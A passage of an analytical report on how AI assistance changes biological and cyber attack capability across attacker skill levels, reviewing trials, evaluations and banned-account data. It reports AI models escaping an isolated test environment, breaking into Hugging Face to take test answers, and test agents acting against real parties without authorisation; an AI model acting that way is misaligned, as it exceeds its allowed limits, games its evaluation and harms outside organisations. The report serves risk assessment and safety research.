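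An assessor can calculate the risk twice, first assuming that attackers keep fixed habits and then assuming that they switch to whatever works best. In the example with two methods, the risk ranges from 14% to 30%. Parnell and colleagues similarly suggest that several credible models may inform decisions better than one. Jackson and colleagues would update their network as new evidence arrives, but evidence that attackers have changed methods may come only after some attacks have succeeded.

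The committee also advised the department to stop estimating how often terrorists would attack. Analysts can rank threats without that frequency if it is the same for every threat, but they need it to calculate expected damage per year. The committee's alternatives still require analysts to decide which attacker to assume. In the model where the attacker responds to the defender's investments, the analyst has to enter limits on the attacker's money and technology. An assessor could run that model once for each type of attacker, let each type choose the best attack within its limits, and then weight the results by the number of attackers of each type.

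## Whether beginners or experts gain more from AI in biology

To model the whole range of attackers, an assessor needs to know how much AI helps people at each skill level. Researchers have run controlled trials of this in biology since 2024. AI has greatly improved beginners' results on written and computer-based tasks, and has helped trained biologists write better plans. The only large laboratory trial tested beginners, and AI had no clear effect on whether they finished the work. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with experts, so the evidence doesn't settle which group gains more.

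### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. None of them had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

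The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from August, GPT-5.

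The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Only nine people did, four with AI and five without it. The table also shows results for one of those tasks, cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
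| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 14 points |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 17 points |

For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The difference in cell culture was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The comparison among those 128 is less reliable, because the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

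Other results suggest that AI gave some help. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than those without it. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, they estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered main outcome.

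The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they observed, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the upper end of the confidence interval would mean a rate of about 17% with it (author's arithmetic). That uplift of almost 11 percentage points would just meet the ten-point condition in Righetti's example threshold.

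The result still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to Righetti, a senior author of the trial, in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of beginners would finish without AI and 27% with it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the result. If a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to be about twice as likely, so they evidently did not expect total risk to rise in proportion to beginners' success in the laboratory.

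The participants had beginners' skills but professional equipment, a stock of materials and 156 hours of laboratory time, which few ordinary attackers would have. They also did not have to set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions, and a determined attacker could continue for longer than their eight weeks. The success rates are therefore not estimates of the chance that a beginner would complete an attack.

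### Why the AI models did not help more

Forecasters had reason to expect a larger effect. METR notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The research group Epoch AI found that AI models had surpassed experts on most public multiple-choice benchmarks related to biological risk.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may make poor use of good answers. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the answer and know what to ask next. Trained scientists can do this, which may explain why other studies have found that AI speeds up their research.

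Their second explanation is that participants did not use the models as well as they could have. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is some evidence against the explanation, though the heavy users may also have been the people who were struggling most.

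Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A later analysis for SecureBio and RAND points to a simpler problem: the models often gave wrong advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on how they chose the materials for one of the core tasks, a step that needed no manual skill.

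The original analysis may overstate how much a lack of hands-on skill held people back. It counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was up to 41%. That rate might have been lower if everyone had received correct advice, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

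SecureBio's Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift. That is plausible for choosing materials, but even with a model that always chose correctly, beginners would still have to do the manual work, and more than half of the 29 failed at it.

Experienced scientists seem to face a similar gap. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but it helps them less in the laboratory. Inexperience with AI is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap among beginners.

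### Written and computer-based tasks

Beginners gained much more from AI on tasks that required no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, with AI for some and only the internet for others. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

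Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, an uplift ratio of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of 12 percentage points (author's arithmetic). Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On one set of tasks, long virology problems, beginners scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, AI helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right information, and the measured uplift would be smaller against a baseline that includes a well-chosen paper or a helpful librarian. But the result is uncertain because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for these problems, and the models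 sometimes refused to answer.

Four of the task sets also had scores from experts without AI, and beginners with AI outscored the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and beginners with AI scored 25%.

This comparison favours the beginners. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while beginners could spend hours on the longer tasks. More importantly, no experts used AI. The results show that beginners with AI can match experts who work quickly without it, but they are not evidence about which group would gain more from AI.

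Beginners also often did worse than the AI models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, nearly twice the score of beginners who had AI. Participants who deferred more to the models generally did better, so many would have improved by copying the models' answers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also found a large effect on written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. That ratio could mean that the success rate quadrupled, from 5% to 20%, or that it less than doubled, from 50% to 82% (author's arithmetic). Estimating how many more people could write such a protocol therefore also requires both groups' success rates.

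Anthropic tested a broader kind of planning before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group without it, a little below the ratio of 2.8 at which Anthropic said concern would begin. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the AI group's average score had been 11% higher (author's arithmetic). One or two unusually good participants could make that difference in groups this small. Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the level of uplift that required stronger protections, and it released the model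 with those protections.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the results of Hong and colleagues with those of Zhang and colleagues and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two trials used many of the same models, so better AI probably doesn't explain the difference. But the tasks also differed in length. Participants in the laboratory trial had to complete a sequence of tasks over weeks, and one unsolved problem could stop them. Zhang and colleagues scored separate problems, so failing one didn't affect the others. AI might help less with long projects than with short questions even if all the work were written.

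### Trials with trained biologists

OpenAI ran one of the few trials that tested two skill levels on the same tasks. In January 2024 it compared 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, with and without GPT-4. The experts gained more on average from AI. On a ten-point scale, it raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points, compared with 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 points, compared with 0.41 for the students. None of these effects was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current models.

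Most of the more recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates, but no experience in weapons or defence work, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, 10 had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

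Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview protocols also scored significantly higher than the control group's, earning about 64% of the available points against 37%. Every protocol contained critical errors, and the best had two. Anthropic points out that experts would have difficulty carrying out even a perfect protocol.

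Differences between AI models in such small trials may not reflect the models themselves. In an earlier trial, biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6. All participants had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days instead of three. The extra day may have helped, or the groups may have differed by chance.

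In a second trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders judged that none of the plans was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. By contrast, experts in relevant fields who tested the model could consistently produce largely feasible plans. A doctorate in biology was therefore not enough to match a specialist, even with AI.

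Anthropic tested whether AI could close this gap in a defensive exercise. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it asked six teams to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

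This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. If background made no difference, two general teams would by chance take the top two places one time in five (author's arithmetic). Chance could also hide a real advantage for specialists. Since every team had AI, the exercise could not measure how much either group gained from it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three general ones, but Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The specialists noticed small technical problems the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though nobody tested this.

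The two exercises suggest that AI can bring a trained biologist close to the level of a specialist in another area, at least in planning. An attacker might then need to recruit fewer kinds of specialist. The general microbiologists already understood laboratory work and scientific evidence, so the result does not extend to people without that training.

### Tasks that nobody or everybody can complete

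A trial can find no uplift when the task is too hard for its participants, as in the example of a two-stage attack. This is called a *floor effect*. The laboratory trial came close to one, since only 6.6% of the control group finished the core tasks. In the protocol trial with trained biologists, no one in any group wrote a flawless protocol. If Anthropic had recorded only that outcome, it would have missed the improvement with Mythos Preview.

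A floor effect can hide a large difference between models. If each of the 18 critical errors is equally likely and independent of the others, someone who makes 6.6 errors on average has a 0.03% chance of making none, and someone who makes 4.3 has a 0.7% chance. The better model would make a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, but a group of 12 people using it would still have a 92% chance of not producing one (author's arithmetic). Real errors are not independent, because a careful person tends to avoid many of them, so the true chances of a flawless protocol could be higher.

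By the same calculation, success could rise quickly from near zero as participants make fewer errors. Anthropic would consider the model's performance notable if participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors. At exactly 1.8, the chance of a flawless protocol would be 15%, about 20 times the chance at 4.3 errors (author's arithmetic). A developer who waited for the first flawless protocols might have little time to prepare safeguards.

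The opposite problem is a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when people can do the task without help. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so no AI system could have produced an uplift ratio above 1.8 (author's arithmetic). Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find this task hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. If a trial had used cell culture to compare beginners with professional biologists, nearly all the professionals would probably have succeeded with or without AI. Their measured uplift would have been close to zero, even if AI could have helped them greatly with harder work.

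Anthropic ran into this ceiling when it asked specialists to test Mythos Preview. Such experts could already devise credible plans without AI, so the company relied mainly on their opinion of how much the model had helped. The median expert said it saved meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None said it gave the kind of insight that only a world-leading expert could offer.

When success rates can't rise much further, speed is a more useful measure. Graders of the exercise with Mythos 5 estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. The teams took 16 hours, or two working days, which would make them about 36 times as fast (author's arithmetic). This figure depends on the graders' estimates, because no team did the work without AI. If the time saving is real, experts could gain a great deal from AI even if no single project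 became more likely to succeed, since they could attempt more projects or abandon bad ones earlier.

Evaluators can reduce both problems by choosing measures that leave room for scores to change. Hong and colleagues counted completed steps, and Anthropic counted critical errors. But a 20% gain in completed steps is not equivalent to a 20% gain in speed, and an assessor can't infer from either how many more attacks would succeed.

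### Comparing gains across skill levels

The next table compares results from three of the trials. The ratios and absolute changes in its last two rows are the author's arithmetic.

| Trial | Participants | Result without AI | Result with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory tasks | Beginners | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
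| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based tasks | Beginners | 5% correct | 17% correct | 3.4 | 12 points |
| Anthropic, written protocol with Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | 37% of points | 64% of points | 1.7 | 27 points |

On written and computer-based work, beginners improved by a larger ratio and trained biologists improved by more percentage points. Righetti's hypothetical estimates follow the same pattern, but this agreement supports them only weakly, because Righetti estimated success in the laboratory and these rows differ in much more than the participants' skill.

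The biologists used a model about a year newer than most of those in the other trials. They worked on one long document for 16 hours, while the beginners in the second row answered many separate questions or wrote code. The scoring also differed, because graders gave the biologists credit for partly correct protocols. Under an all-or-nothing rule, their uplift would have been zero. Any of these differences could account for the pattern.

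Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, but there are few of them and their results differ. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more from AI than beginners, but the result was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI in cell culture. All their participants were close to beginners, so the comparison covered only a narrow range of skill.

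Evidence from tests of Anthropic's models is also mixed. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this impression might arise because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Reports on later models support the warning. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes into their plans. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave better help to people with more expertise, although non-experts using the model also did significantly better than a group with only the internet.

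These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much of the task the AI can do alone. When it can do all of it, the user's skill stops mattering, so the weakest users have the most to gain. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test. If everyone copied its answers, beginners' scores would rise from 5% to 58% and experts' from 22% to 58%. By the author's calculation, beginners would gain more both as a ratio (11 versus 2.6) and in percentage points (53 versus 36).

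Experts may gain more from AI when the user has to choose the right question, correct the answer or carry out the work. Suppose an AI system's advice would solve 80% of problems if followed properly. An expert who can use nine-tenths of the good advice would solve 72% of problems, while a beginner who can use one-fifth would solve 16%. If they could solve 30% and 2% without AI, the expert would gain 42 percentage points and the beginner 14, though the beginner's success rate would be 8 times as high as before and the expert's 2.4 times.

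Benchmarks mostly measure what an AI can do alone, so high scores are better evidence of uplift on tasks of the first kind. For attacks that require laboratory work, high scores can overstate what beginners would achieve. Scores can also understate what experts would achieve if the expert and the AI correct each other's mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, even the beginners in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 28% with AI, compared with 21% for the best model alone. However, a few participants found some of those questions online, which could have inflated their scores.

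To separate the effect of skill from the effect of the task, researchers would have to give beginners and experts the same laboratory work and let half of each group use the same AI models. The work would have to be hard enough that experts sometimes fail and easy enough that beginners sometimes succeed. A trial would need about 80 experts with AI and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their success rate from 20% to 40% (author's arithmetic). Anthropic's groups had 6 to 12 participants each.

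In the METR essay, Righetti calls for piloting such expert trials now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and success in original research harder to define. The trial with beginners cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. AI companies released four new leading models while its participants were still in the laboratory.

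## Whether skill still matters in AI-assisted hacking

An AI agent can carry out a whole hacking task on a computer by itself, whereas laboratory work still needs a person's hands. In the 2024 and 2025 trials, AI only advised human hackers and had no clear effect at any skill level. By 2026, AI agents could break into test networks with almost no guidance, so the user's skill now matters much less for break-ins of this kind. Skill probably still matters against the hardest targets and in the parts of a crime before and after the break-in.

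### Trials with beginners and experts

Few controlled studies compare hackers of different skill levels. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 volunteers at Meta, half experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff from other fields. Each volunteer had an hour to attack a practice system without AI, then an hour to attack a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With AI, the beginners completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no beginner completed a whole attack. Everyone used AI in the second hour, so practice alone could explain the beginners' gain.

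*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial studied attackers below expert level, so it compared novices with more technical participants, not professional hackers.

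Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These results suggest that AI helps novices more, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. The speed comparison also covers only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished.

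AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them throughout. The models also refused to answer half of the participants who used them, so an attacker using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which the model runs commands itself instead of telling the user what to type. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a program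 stalled.

As in biology, the least skilled users have the most to gain when the AI can do the whole task. But someone who gets a written answer in biology still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a hacking agent can carry out the break-in for the user.

Sperisen and colleagues did not test the agents with real novices, some of whom might have struggled to install the software. One model also saved time by using progress that a different model had left behind on a target. The retest used newer models and also had them work more independently, so it cannot show which change caused the difference in results.

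*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a hacking contest in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Across all skill levels, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box suggests that entry-level users can lack the knowledge to check the AI's output or direct it well.

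This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because teams with AI may have differed from the others in ability or effort. The result also depends on how success is measured. Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI solved only 1.69 times as many challenges as those without, but elite teams that combined AI with human oversight worked three to four times as fast.

### Attacks without human guidance

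The AI Security Institute measures how much hacking an AI can do alone by how long the same work would take a human expert. Its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February, the institute had estimated that this task length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year (author's arithmetic). Claude Mythos Preview then did much better than the trend predicted. It completed all six of the institute's longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt.

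The institute also builds simulated company networks, called *cyber ranges*, in which a model has to complete a long attack. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

In December 2026 the institute reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls than one of its predecessors and, unlike that predecessor, no planted route to compromise. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026) gives the time and cost of the runs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

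| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An amateur could afford these costs. RAND's lowest level, OC1, describes one person with several days and up to $1,000, enough for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost (author's arithmetic). An evaluator who assumed that an OC1 attacker had this model could therefore no longer treat such a network as out of reach.

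However, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an amateur would first have to get round them or obtain an unguarded model of similar ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Staff who notice an intrusion can cut it off, and an experienced hacker may be better than a beginner at helping an agent avoid detection. RAND and the institute both want future tests to include active defenders.

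Money may partly replace skill. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 got further through an attack when given more computing. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, but they were logarithmic, so each further improvement took more computing than the last. An unskilled attacker with a large budget could still get more from a model than a skilled one who can afford only a short run.

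Human expertise can add more on the hardest problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. An expert working with the AI might solve some of these, but Irregular's results do not cover such teams.

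### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human attacker. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a set of hacking problems in an isolated environment, and had made them less likely to refuse (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers.

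Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system drove "end to end". No person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. This is strong evidence that a real intrusion no longer requires a skilled human operator, at least when a model has enough computing power and few restrictions.

The AI Security Institute discovered a similar lapse the same month. Agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

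But the Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence of what an unskilled criminal could do. OpenAI's staff set up the test, told the models to look for advanced ways to exploit software, and supplied a large amount of computing and a prototype that the public could not use. The models only had to obtain some test answers. A beginner with an ordinary subscription would have had far fewer resources and would also have needed to make money and escape punishment.

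The user's skill plays almost no part in the Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and that the AI Security Institute thinks the Zero Energy results support this rating. For such a model, an attacker profile based on hacking skill leaves out two more important factors, which are who can get access to the model and how much computing they can afford.

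### Skill among 832 banned accounts

Evidence from real attackers supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that SaferAI's models also use. The 13,873 recorded actions covered all 14 tactics in the catalogue.

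Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Up to 35 points for the attacker, including intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- Up to 35 points for how much the model could contribute to the harm, including whether the attacker used it through a tool that can act by itself.
- Up to 30 points for actual or potential impact.

Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and tool use. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other components (author's arithmetic). The number of techniques an attacker used was just as poor a guide. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

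The attackers' requests to the model were more informative. Most used it to prepare, and 67% asked for help writing malicious software. Only 54 accounts used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues report that more attackers of low and middling skill were using AI in live operations, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

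Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's skill is a weak predictor of how much help they get from AI. The data support the narrower claim that, among the attackers Anthropic caught and could describe, skill was a poor guide to how worrying their use of Claude was. Guru and colleagues explain that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also has no baseline, so it does not measure how much AI helped the attacker.

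The sample could also hide part of the effect of skill. The most skilled attackers may have avoided detection or used models on their own computers, and people who achieved nothing noteworthy may have left too little detail to analyse. Missing both groups would narrow the range of skill and results in the sample, making a link between the two harder to detect. Claude may also have graded some skilled hackers as beginners because they gave short instructions to a capable agent.

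Guru and colleagues also removed skill from the score and found that the ranking of accounts hardly changed. This is weak evidence that skill is unimportant, because skill was only one of several items in a 35-point component, and removing almost any item of that size would have left the ranking much the same.

### What people still contributed

The highest-scoring attacker, a state-linked espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike them, it had built software that let Claude Code operate existing hacking tools and carry out successive stages of an attack. The group successfully attacked government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Its members set the strategy and controlled the final theft of data, while the AI did much of the work in between and adapted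 when it found something unexpected.

A comparison with RAND's retest and the Hugging Face incident shows how the human contribution varies.

| Case | Hacking skill of the people involved | What people supplied | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's retest on practice systems | None needed in the prompts | The targets, simple instructions and help with stalled programs | Solved every challenge |
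| GTG-1002's espionage | Enough to build an automated attack system | Strategy, software around the model and control of the final theft | Much of the reconnaissance, break-ins and movement inside networks |
| Hugging Face | No attacker | The test, computing power and models with few restrictions | Escaped the test, chose the target and broke in |

GTG-1002 was already capable, so AI mainly saved it labour. One person can oversee several agents at once, so a group might attack more targets with the same number of people. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that even states have struggled to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale, and that AI will ease this shortage. If so, AI may let strong attackers carry out more attacks and make weak attackers more likely to succeed.

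The group used some of its skill to build the software around the model. Guru and colleagues expect this to become the main difference between attackers, so skill would still matter, but for a different task. That may not last long, because Claude Code already includes much of the software an agent needs, and RAND's researchers used it to solve their challenges without building an elaborate system of their own.

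### A comparison with software work

Ordinary programming provides more data on how skill affects results with AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure of success required firm evidence, such as code passing its tests.

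| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, not of programming. An accountant who has never used a programming language can count as an expert if they know exactly what a script for checking accounts must do. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond novice level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users.

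Similarly, a criminal who can't program but understands how a company approves payments might get more from a hacking agent than a programmer who doesn't understand the approval process. The figures also suggest that complete beginners would still be at a disadvantage, partly because they give up when something goes wrong.

The comparison has limits. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same conversations, so a user whose session went smoothly may have seemed more expert. There was no group without AI, so the figures measure success rather than uplift. Hacking also differs from programming, because a programmer has to produce software that does what someone wants, while a hacker may need only one flaw that works and can tell at once whether it does.

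### Before and after the break-in

The main argument that skill still matters is that breaking in is only part of an attack. A criminal also has to find a victim worth attacking, obtain servers and accounts that don't lead back to them, turn the access into money and avoid arrest. AI may not supply these rungs of CSIS's ladder, and none of the trials described here tested whether beginners could do all this with AI.

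Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of breaking in from 1% to 90% and a criminal gang's from 60% to 90%. Suppose also that, after breaking in, the beginner has a 5% chance of getting paid and escaping arrest and the gang has a 60% chance, with or without AI.

| Attacker | Whole crime without AI | Whole crime with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.05% | 4.5% | 90 | 4.5 points |
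| Criminal gang | 36% | 54% | 1.5 | 18 points |

AI has made the two attackers equally good at breaking in, but the gang is still 12 times as likely to profit from the crime (author's arithmetic). An evaluator who scored only the break-in would wrongly conclude that skill no longer matters.

Some of these barriers are weakening. In April 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that GPT-5.5 could find flaws and write code to exploit them but struggled with "the hardest part of hacking: deciding". Three months later, OpenAI's models identified Hugging Face as a worthwhile target on their own. This was easier than choosing a company that will pay a ransom, because the models only had to guess where some files were.

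Avoiding arrest may be harder for people who rely on a commercial AI service, since the developer can see what they ask for. Anthropic has banned 832 accounts, which is evidence that this monitoring catches some attackers. But victims may not be able to tell who attacked them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face found out five days after its public disclosure, when OpenAI came forward.

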